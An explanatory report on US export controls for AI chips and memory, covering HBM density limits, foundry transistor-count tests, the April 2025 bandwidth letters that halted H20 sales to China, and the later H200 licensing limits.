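The license requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, unless the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered elsewhere. Foreign-made memory also needs a license if it meets the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The controls needed this provision because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied most of the world's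 HBM. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls.

### Which kinds of memory exceed the limit?

The densities below use typical bandwidths and approximate package sizes from manufacturers. For example, an HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimeters, or 92 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

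| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Above 2? | Below 3.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6X graphics memory | 84 | 168 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2, fastest versions | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | Yes | Just above |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Yes | No |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Yes | No |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | Yes | No |

The limit of 2 separates HBM from ordinary memory. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 uses the type of graphics memory in the table, and its 12 memory chips together provide about 1,000 GB/s. Each chip would need four times its bandwidth to reach the limit.

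BIS did not explain why it chose a threshold of 2, but the exact number matters less for memory than it did for processors. Nvidia could disable part of a processor to bring it just under a threshold and still have a useful product. HBM is valuable because of its bandwidth, and an HBM3 stack would have to lose almost three-quarters of that bandwidth to fall to 2.

A manufacturer could in principle enlarge the package instead, since its area counts. HBM2 would need 128 square millimeters, slightly more than it takes up now. HBM3 would need about 410, half the area of an H100's processor die. Several packages of that size would hardly fit around a processor, and the wires to them would be longer.

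### The exception for slower HBM

The 3.3 in the table is the upper limit for License Exception HBM, which lets companies ship some HBM without applying for a license. The limit falls between ordinary HBM2 and HBM2E. The fastest HBM2 is just over it and would qualify if the stack were 2% larger.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) sets out the conditions:

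- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, and its ultimate parent must not be in China or another embargoed country.
- For shipments to China, the company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly.
- The exporter must ship the memory straight to the site that will package it with the processor. It cannot sell through a distributor, and it cannot use the exception for a packaging site at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.
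- The finished chip must stay below the 3A090 thresholds. A temporary license allows some exceptions at American and allied packaging sites.

The remaining checks depend on who owns the packaging site. An American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to their designer. Any other packaging company must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them. If an exporter ships 100,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 98,500, the 1.5% gap exceeds the 1% that BIS allows. The exporter must then resolve the discrepancy before it sends the chips on or ships more memory to the companies involved. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

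BIS expected only ten such notifications a year. The exception suits ordinary products that use older HBM but is of little use to a Chinese AI chip company that wants HBM2E.

### Why the H20's memory did not count

Paragraph 3A090.c does not cover a package that combines HBM with a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. The exporter classifies the whole package by its TPP and performance density instead. BIS considered the controls on the finished product sufficient to address any concern about the memory inside it.

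Under the rule, memory remains under 3A090.c when the attached logic only controls it and connects it to other chips. BIS specified this because a modern HBM stack sits on a small logic chip that manages the flow of data, so a seller could otherwise have called almost any stack a combination of memory and logic.

Each of the H20's memory stacks supplies about 670 GB/s from an area of 110 square millimeters. That is a density of 6.1 GB/s per square millimeter, three times the limit. A stack shipped alone to China would have needed a license and would not have qualified for the exception. The stacks in an H20 needed neither a license nor the exception, because the chip's low TPP and performance density kept the whole package outside 3A090.

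This gap was large. If IFP was right that about one million H20s were in China by April 2025, they contained about six million stacks, at six per chip, with a combined bandwidth of 4 billion GB/s. The largest published estimate of China's separate HBM stockpile is 13 million stacks, which would supply about 5.3 billion GB/s if they were all HBM2E. On these estimates, H20s had brought in about three-quarters as much memory bandwidth as the stockpile that worried BIS. But a Chinese company could use an H20's memory only with Nvidia's slow processor, while it could put separate stacks on its own chip.

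### What China bought before the limit

Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, depended on foreign memory. Wang reported in *Export Controls and HBM*, written just after the December rule, that the latest Ascends used HBM2 and HBM2E from SK Hynix and Samsung.

Chinese companies had expected the restriction. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more Samsung HBM since early that year. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. According to Asia Times, most of the buyers wanted HBM2E.

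Wang gives a lower share, 20% for all of 2024, and estimates that Chinese AI chips accounted for only 1% of the world's HBM consumption that year. Because Samsung was one of the two largest suppliers, these numbers are hard to reconcile unless much of the memory was stored rather than used.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips at about eight stacks per chip. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites a later SemiAnalysis figure of 11.4 million stacks for Chinese companies as a group, which would be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. Both figures are outside estimates.

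According to the same summary, Huawei has enough processor dies for 805,000 910Cs a year. At that rate it would use 6.4 million stacks annually, so 11.4 million would last about 21 months. If Huawei got all of them and started in January 2025, they would run out in roughly autumn 2026. The month between the rule's release and its compliance date gave buyers more time to prepare, but they had already been stockpiling for most of a year.

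### Memory recovered from finished packages

The exemption for packaged memory may also have opened a route for new memory to reach China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleges that a distributor sold Samsung HBM2E to a chip design company, which had another firm package it with a cheap 16-nanometer processor die. The design company then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packaging firm used weak solder with a low melting point to make this easier.

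The analysts' main published evidence is a steep rise in the distributor's revenue after the controls began, which fits the allegation but does not prove where the memory went. They describe the shipments as technically allowed because the packages stayed below the arithmetic thresholds. But to be exempt, a package must also have processing as its dominant function, and it is hard to see how a minimal processor attached to several stacks of expensive memory would meet that condition. An exporter could still argue that it does, since BIS gave no measure of dominance, such as a minimum TPP per unit of memory bandwidth.

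Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times the normal price. The high price is better evidence that the controls worked than the shortage is, because HBM was scarce for everyone. Wang noted that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their production until late 2025.

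### Could China make its own HBM?

The December rule also restricted equipment for making HBM. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the layers of an HBM stack, and the manufacturer has to etch a deep, narrow hole for each one. BIS added a license requirement for machines that can etch these holes quickly and evenly to a depth of at least ten times their width.

BIS also changed how it identifies advanced factories for DRAM, the type of memory chip in HBM stacks. Exporters need a license to supply such factories in China. The old test was a manufacturing process of 18 nanometers or less. In December BIS replaced it with two measurements from an industry roadmap, so a factory counted as advanced if its DRAM had either a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a storage density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

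Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the two limits to 0.0026 square micrometers and 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. The roadmap had described a theoretical 18-nanometer memory chip, but the chips that factories made at that level had larger cells and lower densities. The rule also added a test for more than 3,000 through-silicon vias on a die, a sign that the manufacturer intends to stack it.

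CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2 when Wang wrote in December 2024. Samsung had begun in 2016. Wang expected CXMT to need six to eight years to match the most advanced HBM then available, and possibly longer because of the equipment controls.

CXMT moved faster than that. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in 2026 that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, three generations beyond HBM2. Reuters' sources said in October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said mass production was possible in 2027.

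Quantity and cost are still serious problems. According to Reuters, only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of good ones. One source said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. HBM3-level performance would still be a large improvement for Huawei, since HBM3 has twice the bandwidth of the HBM2E in its stockpile.

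Wang had predicted that China would feel the restrictions in late 2025 or 2026, and this part of the forecast was correct. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder for them to increase production. Increases of that size are plausible given Wang's estimate that HBM accounts for at least half the cost of an AI chip. If memory is half the cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by 50%.

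Several analysts regard memory as the tightest limit on Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls HBM "the bottleneck", and the research group Epoch AI expects that Chinese HBM production will not grow enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. A shortage of processor dies may also matter. Notebookcheck blamed shortages of both HBM and dies for an expected ceiling of about a million 910Cs in 2026.

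### Why a foundry needs a test it can check

The TPP and density thresholds did not address a problem for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry can measure a die, but it usually has to rely on the customer to say how fast the finished chip will be.

BIS gave several reasons for this in the January 2025 rule. A contract may bar the foundry from analyzing the customer's design file, and even with the file, a chip's performance can be hard to determine. The foundry may also hand over the dies before they are packaged. A customer could order a die that looks harmless on its own and have another company combine several of them into a restricted chip.

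In 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. It now acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. Nvidia's L4, for example, falls under 3A090.a even though it has 35.8 billion transistors and uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

BIS wrote that companies had made "persistent efforts to evade the controls" through intermediaries and shell companies. Since 2020, the United States had restricted the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but according to Design & Reuse, Huawei's supply of dies for the 910C included a stockpile from TSMC.

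BIS therefore chose two properties that manufacturers can verify. A foundry knows which process it used to make a die, and it can confirm the finished package's transistor count with the company that assembles it.

### How the presumption works

The rule begins with a presumption that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, is in 3A090.a and is for data centers. Foundries and packaging companies must apply this presumption when they want to ship such a chip. The AI Diffusion Rule had just extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide, so the presumption applied to shipments to any country.

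A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer vouches for the chip.** BIS accepts a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density from 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Until April 13, 2026, it also accepted one from designers based in Taiwan and many other countries outside China, provided they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. After that date, such designers had to apply for approval and could rely on this route for only 180 days.
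- **The foundry packages the chip itself** outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packaging company** makes the same statement. BIS initially listed 24 of these.

The first route matters because many harmless chips have high transistor counts. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and would fail the 30-billion test, but Apple can vouch for it.

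The count covers all the advanced logic dies in a package, so two dies of 20 billion transistors each exceed the limit together. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If the process can fit 140 million, a die of 200 square millimeters has at most 28 billion transistors and passes. A die of 240 square millimeters could have 33.6 billion, which would exceed the limit. The real number is often much lower because designers rarely fill a die completely, so the foundry may then use design software for a closer estimate.

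BIS allowed higher counts for packages without HBM, but only from 2027:

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate limit given |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS did not explain these numbers, but ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, and a package without HBM is less likely to be a leading AI chip. The omission of 2028 looks like an oversight. Read literally, the rule would return the limit for packages without HBM to 30 billion that year before raising it to 40 billion. The table shows the limits as BIS issued them, before it changed the foundry rule in November 2026.

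BIS explained in the rule's preamble that foundries must presume a chip is restricted if its package exceeds the transistor limit and no approved designer has vouched for it. One paragraph of the regulation instead applies this presumption to packages "below 30 billion transistors", which would mean presuming that the smaller chips are restricted. The other paragraphs follow the preamble, so BIS probably copied the wrong phrase by mistake.

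### How well does the transistor count identify AI chips?

BIS wrote that a package below the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's own chips give some reason for doubt:

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | TPP at 29 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 35.8 | 1,940 | 54 | 1,570 |
| A100 | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 | 2,670 |
| H100 | 80 | 15,824 | 198 | 5,740 |

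The last column assumes that a designer shrinks each chip without changing the balance of its parts. The reduced L4 would fall just below the lowest TPP threshold of 1,600. The reduced A100 and H100 would keep their performance densities of 6.0 and 19.4, so both would still be in 3A090.a, and the reduced H100 would also exceed a TPP of 4,800. A real design would change that balance somewhat. This would hardly matter for the H100, but the A100's density is only 2% above the threshold of 5.92, so a slightly less dense version would fall into 3A090.b.

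Passing the transistor test removes the presumption, but the chip's actual TPP and density still determine its classification, so it may still need a license. A dishonest customer could order a 29-billion-transistor AI chip and lie about its speed, and the transistor count would give the foundry no reason to doubt the claim.

The test also does little to stop people from recovering memory from packages. Nvidia's V100, made on a process closely related to 16-nanometer technology, has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimeters. At that density, 30 billion transistors would take almost 1,160 square millimeters, but standard machines can print a single die of at most 858. A package with one cheap 16-nanometer die would therefore stay below the 30 billion limit, however much HBM the packaging company put beside it.

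## How did the April 2025 letters limit bandwidth, and what became of the H20?

In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licenses for chips with high memory bandwidth, including the H20. It did this through private letters to chip companies and left the published thresholds unchanged. Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip now needed a license if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Three months later the government agreed to license the H20, but by the time the licenses came, Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold almost none.

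### The letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel

Nvidia (2025) reported that the government told it on April 9 that exporting the H20 to China required a license. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The requirement also covers any other chip that reaches the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a later Nvidia filing. It applies to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of them.

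The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The 2022 supercomputer control normally applies only when an exporter knows its products are going to such a supercomputer, but it also lets BIS notify a company that its shipments carry this risk. The company then needs a license regardless of what it knows about the buyer.

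On the day Nvidia disclosed the letter, IFP argued that Tencent had probably broken this control and that DeepSeek probably had too, with the cluster that trained V3. Here too, whether the cluster broke the control depends on which 32-bit speed counts. If the H800 kept the H100's 32-bit speeds, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips reached about 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, below the limit of 200, but about 1,010 in the less precise matrix format.

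The risk of supercomputer use explains the legal route better than it explains the limits. BIS defines a supercomputer by its arithmetic speed, which was the H20's weak point, but the letters restricted memory and interconnect bandwidth. A chip with half the H20's arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would also have needed a license, even though a supercomputer would require twice as many of them. Limiting bandwidth makes more sense if officials were worried about inference, but they did not give that as their reason.

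AMD faced the same requirement for the MI308, its China-specific chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls covered the MI308, the H20 and their equivalents, and that in after-hours trading AMD's shares fell 7.6% and Nvidia's fell almost 7%. AMD expected charges of up to about $800 million.

The three bandwidth limits come from Intel's notice to its customers. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) lists them and dates the notice to the week before the article, the same week as Nvidia's letter. investingLive's *Financial Times reports that Intel will need license to export AI chips* (2025) gives the same figures and adds that a chip needs a license if it has that much bandwidth "or more". Both articles rely on one Financial Times report, so they do not confirm each other.

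Intel had followed the same plan as Nvidia. TechNode (2024) reported that the two Chinese versions of Intel's Gaudi 3 would reach 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 1,835 for the original, a cut of 92%. That gives a TPP of 2,368, the same as the H20's. Both versions kept the original's 128 GB of memory and 3,700 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That bandwidth alone was more than enough to require a license under the new limits.

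### Working the H20 through the limits

Interconnect bandwidth in the table includes NVLink and PCIe traffic in both directions, as it did under the 2022 rule. For comparison, the table also includes the L20, one of the two smaller chips Nvidia designed alongside the H20, and the RTX Pro 6000D, the H20's intended replacement.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (limit 1,400 GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (limit 1,100 GB/s) | Sum (limit 1,700 GB/s) | License under the letters? |
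|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 | No |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | No |

The H20's memory bandwidth and its combined memory and interconnect bandwidth are each almost three times the permitted level. But its interconnect bandwidth (900 GB/s of NVLink plus 128 GB/s of PCIe) is about 7% below the limit. If officials meant the interconnect limit to cover the H20 as well, they either set it slightly too high or counted the bandwidth differently.

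The reported limits are also much stricter on memory bandwidth than Nvidia's own description. Taken literally, that description restricts a chip for its memory bandwidth only if it matches the H20's 4,000 GB/s, so Nvidia could have sold China a chip with 3,900 GB/s. Its next chip had about 1,398 GB/s, which is hard to explain unless Nvidia was working to the same 1,400 GB/s limit as Intel. That makes the chip better evidence for the limit than a second news summary would be.

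### Why limit the sum as well?

The government has not published a reason for the third limit, but the H20 illustrates its effect. Each of the chip's six memory stacks supplies about 670 GB/s. Under the two separate limits alone, Nvidia could have removed four stacks and kept every link at full speed. The modified chip would have had about 1,340 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,028 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, both within their limits.

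The sum of those figures is 2,368 GB/s, so the combined limit rules that chip out. Nvidia would have to choose between memory and links:

- With two stacks, the interconnect bandwidth would have to fall from 1,028 GB/s to under 360, including PCIe.
- With the links at full speed, Nvidia could keep only one stack, for a sum of 1,698 GB/s.

This matters because buyers can make up for slow memory by connecting more chips. A server with eight H20s has a combined memory bandwidth of 32,000 GB/s. Twenty-four of the two-stack chips would have about the same, and with links as fast as the H100's they could share a large model fairly efficiently. With links held below 360 GB/s, each chip would spend more time waiting for the others and do less work.

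The combined limit also makes it harder to disguise memory traffic as interconnect traffic. A designer could attach some of the memory to a separate chip and let the processor read it over its links. With only the separate limits, the processor could draw nearly 1,400 GB/s from its own memory and nearly 1,100 GB/s from the other chip, for a total of nearly 2,500 GB/s. The combined limit keeps the total under 1,700 GB/s however the designer labels the traffic. It is unclear whether BIS intended this effect.

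A designer who leaves out fast links can still use nearly all of the 1,400 GB/s for memory. Nvidia did this, which is the obvious choice for inference on a single card.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia had planned to use HBM in its next chip for China, but after the April letters it was expected to switch to GDDR7, the memory in its newest gaming cards, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025). Two ordinary HBM3 stacks supply 1,638 GB/s, which exceeds the letters' memory limit, so a designer could use only one at full speed. GDDR7 could reach almost 1,400 GB/s and provide far more capacity than one HBM3 stack.

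Nvidia has not published specifications for the resulting card, but Tom's Hardware reports that several sources put its memory bandwidth at about 1,398 GB/s, only 0.1% below the limit. The card's hardware supports this figure. The standard RTX Pro 6000 moves data over a connection 512 bits wide, and Akamai's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, a copy of Nvidia's datasheet, gives it 1,597 GB/s. In a benchmark listing covered by Tom's Hardware, the 6000D had a 448-bit connection. At the same speed per bit:

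1,597 × 448 ÷ 512 = 1,397 GB/s

Nvidia could therefore get under the limit by leaving out an eighth of the memory, which reduced it from 96 GB to 84 GB. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's RTX 6000D aims to restore lost ground in China* gave an earlier figure of about 1,100 GB/s, which does not fit this hardware. The article describes the bandwidth as "bidirectional", so the figure may be a confusion with the interconnect limit.

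The 6000D also had to stay under the 2023 arithmetic thresholds. The standard server card does roughly 2,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits without sparsity, for a TPP of about 8,000. The 6000D has 17% fewer processing cores than the standard card, which would lower the TPP only to about 6,600. Nvidia must have slowed the matrix arithmetic much further, to a TPP below 2,400 if it wanted to sell the card for data centers without notifying BIS.

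The new limits effectively restricted decode speed, which the 2023 thresholds had not. The 6000D can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits in memory, but it can produce at most 1,398 ÷ 70 = 20 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 on the H20. Matching one H20's memory bandwidth takes about three 6000D cards, which can exchange data only over PCIe, a connection poorly suited to tensor parallelism.

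Nvidia aimed to ship up to two million of the cards by the end of 2025, according to Notebookcheck. Chinese companies showed little interest. Tom's Hardware reported in September that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card available through unofficial sellers, cost half as much and was faster at the same inference work. The RTX 5090 has about 1,790 GB/s of memory bandwidth, though only 32 GB of memory. Shortly afterwards, China reportedly told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this might be the real reason for the weak demand. Because the two explanations surfaced within days of each other, it is impossible to tell from sales alone how the card would have done in an open market.

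### How a private letter differs from a published rule

Because a letter takes effect when it arrives, Nvidia did not get the month or so that BIS had allowed exporters before the October 2023 rule and the HBM controls applied. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks of the quarter before the letter, and the letter stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion in the less than three weeks that remained. Those blocked shipments would have averaged roughly $130 million a day, twice the earlier rate. At the average price of $12,000 that IFP uses, delaying the restriction until the end of the quarter would have let about 200,000 more H20s into China.

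A letter covers only the companies that receive it, so another company with a similar chip could in principle keep exporting, whereas a published threshold covers every exporter, including companies that do not yet exist. The April letters were still broader than a ban on named products, because they also applied to any future chip above the limits. Otherwise, Nvidia could have avoided the ban by renaming the H20 or changing it slightly.

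Outsiders also learn much less from a letter. The government informed Nvidia by letter on April 9, but Nvidia did not disclose this until April 15. Earlier in the week of the disclosure, Data Center Dynamics notes, reports said the administration had decided against new H20 restrictions after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Securities law requires a listed company to disclose an event this important to investors, but not to publish technical limits. Without Intel's notice, the public might not know the numbers at all, and the definitions behind them are still not public. If the interconnect limit counts traffic in one direction only, for example, the H20 is less than half as close to it as the table suggests.

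A letter is also easier to reverse than a published threshold. BIS has to issue an amendment to loosen a threshold, and it normally explains the change. With the letters, officials could start approving applications one company at a time, on terms they negotiated in private.

Some senators wanted to put the limits into law. The US Senate's bipartisan *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) defined an advanced chip partly by the 2023 measures and partly by the exact three limits in Intel's notice. It would have applied those limits to every company selling data-center chips. The Commerce Department could have added new technical measures only after three years, and only after publishing them for public comment. The bill would also have required exporters to offer the chips to American buyers first, for at least 15 business days, and the department to refuse any license application that did not certify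 this.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to address Trump's decision to allow H20 exports. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the bill would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with its recent chip deals with China. Congress left the bill out of that year's defense act.

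### What the letter cost Nvidia

Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. It took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on April 27, below that maximum because it could reuse some of the materials. Without the charge, its adjusted gross margin would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%.

The charge does not include lost sales. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 products that quarter and expected to lose about $8.0 billion in sales the next. At $12,000 each, the total would have bought about 875,000 H20s. IFP estimated that one million were already in China, so in less than four months the letter blocked the sale of almost as many H20s as Chinese companies had acquired since the chip's launch. The count is rough because H20 revenue may include servers and other equipment, but the effect was clearly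 large.

### The July reversal and the 15% share

On July 14, 2025, three months after officials had called the license requirement indefinite, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. The requirement stayed in place, and the government began issuing H20 licenses in August.

As an unusual condition of the licenses, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. A 15% share of $8 billion in quarterly sales would have been $1.2 billion.

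Critics doubted that the arrangement was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. The White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Critics also argued that a payment did nothing to reduce the danger if the H20 was dangerous enough to restrict, and that there was no reason to require a license if it was harmless.

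### Did the H20 belong in China?

Officials gave several reasons for allowing sales again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to come to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Sacks argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad.

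The H20's memory bandwidth and measured decode speeds show that, for inference, the claim that it was too weak to matter is wrong. The argument about Huawei is stronger, because Nvidia's software is a large part of its advantage, and Chinese programmers who keep using it have less reason to help improve Huawei's. Former officials and other security specialists who wrote to Lutnick in July thought the H20 would instead speed up China's most advanced AI work and add to its military's computing power.

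The effect of H20 sales depends largely on whether the chips would have replaced Chinese ones or added to them. If memory and processor dies limit Huawei's output, as most analysts believe, Huawei would have sold everything it could make in 2025 with or without competition from Nvidia, and H20s would mostly have added to China's supply. Over a longer period, competition could have lowered Huawei's prices and reduced its research funding, so the administration's argument is stronger over several years than over one.

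The trade argument is that the chips are something to bargain with, whether or not they are safe to sell. Critics answered that bargaining with them would encourage Beijing to seek further relaxations of the controls in later negotiations.

### Beijing discourages purchases

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and reportedly took Lutnick's remark about dependence as an insult. Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the chip.

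On September 15, China's competition regulator also issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia. China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on the condition that it treat Chinese customers fairly. The regulator concluded that Nvidia had broken this condition by offering those customers degraded products to comply with US export controls. On the regulator's reading, selling a China-specific chip designed to meet US rules violated Nvidia's commitments in China.

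Sales remained close to zero. Fortune reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. According to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 revenue in the next quarter was about $50 million, which is roughly 4,000 chips at IFP's price. That was about 1% of what Nvidia had sold in the ten weeks before the April letter. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said that sizable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical problems and growing competition in China.

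Beijing's reaction lends some support to the administration's view. Chinese officials probably thought H20 sales would hurt their own chipmakers, since they would have had little reason to turn the chips away if they expected them only to strengthen China's AI companies. They may also have been holding out for a better chip. Either way, the American plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia could not work through the H20 because those developers did not buy it.

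### The H20 in late 2026

Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in July 2026 still listed the April 2025 license requirement. The company wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the sales that Nvidia's US licenses would have permitted, and that Nvidia had been unable to sell its H20 inventory. The $50 million of H20 revenue from 2025 was either a small exception or came from customers outside China.

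Attention had meanwhile moved to the faster H200, which the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow Nvidia to sell to China. The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. In November 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-center products to China and had included none in its forecast, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say whether the halt was permanent. US license requirements could not reverse earlier sales, and the H20s that Chinese companies had bought before April 2025 were still running.

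## What limits has the government applied since it allowed the H200 in December 2025?

Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them. In November 2026 the government also began requiring licenses for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centers are. The 3A090 thresholds did not change, so they still determine which chips need a license.

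According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. He had also considered allowing a Blackwell chip, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026). BIS carried out the decision with a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

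### What the January limits decide

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia still needs a license to sell it to China. The January limits only affect how officials review the application. If a chip is below both limits and the exporter meets the rule's other conditions, officials decide case by case and can still refuse. If the chip reaches either limit, they start from a presumption of denial.

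The milder review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Tencent would therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Germany. BIS did not explain this difference.

The rule's term for memory bandwidth is "total DRAM bandwidth", meaning the combined rate at which the chip exchanges data with all its DRAM, including HBM in the chip's package and separate memory chips on the circuit board. Unlike the December 2024 limit on separate HBM stacks, this measure does not depend on the memory's area.

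A chip can also reach memory through its links to other chips. BIS counts all memory traffic toward total DRAM bandwidth except traffic that already counts as interconnect bandwidth. Data moving between chips in the same package does not count as interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot avoid the DRAM bandwidth limit by putting another chip between the processor and its HBM.

The January rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, so a chip could in principle read data from memory outside its package at any speed. The April 2025 letters covered this case by limiting the sum of memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must now declare a chip's interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power consumption, but none of these has a limit.

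### Working through the H200, MI325X and B200

The TPP figures below use 8-bit speeds. The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed, and their scores of 15,832 (1,979 × 8) and 15,824 differ only because of rounding.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
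| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

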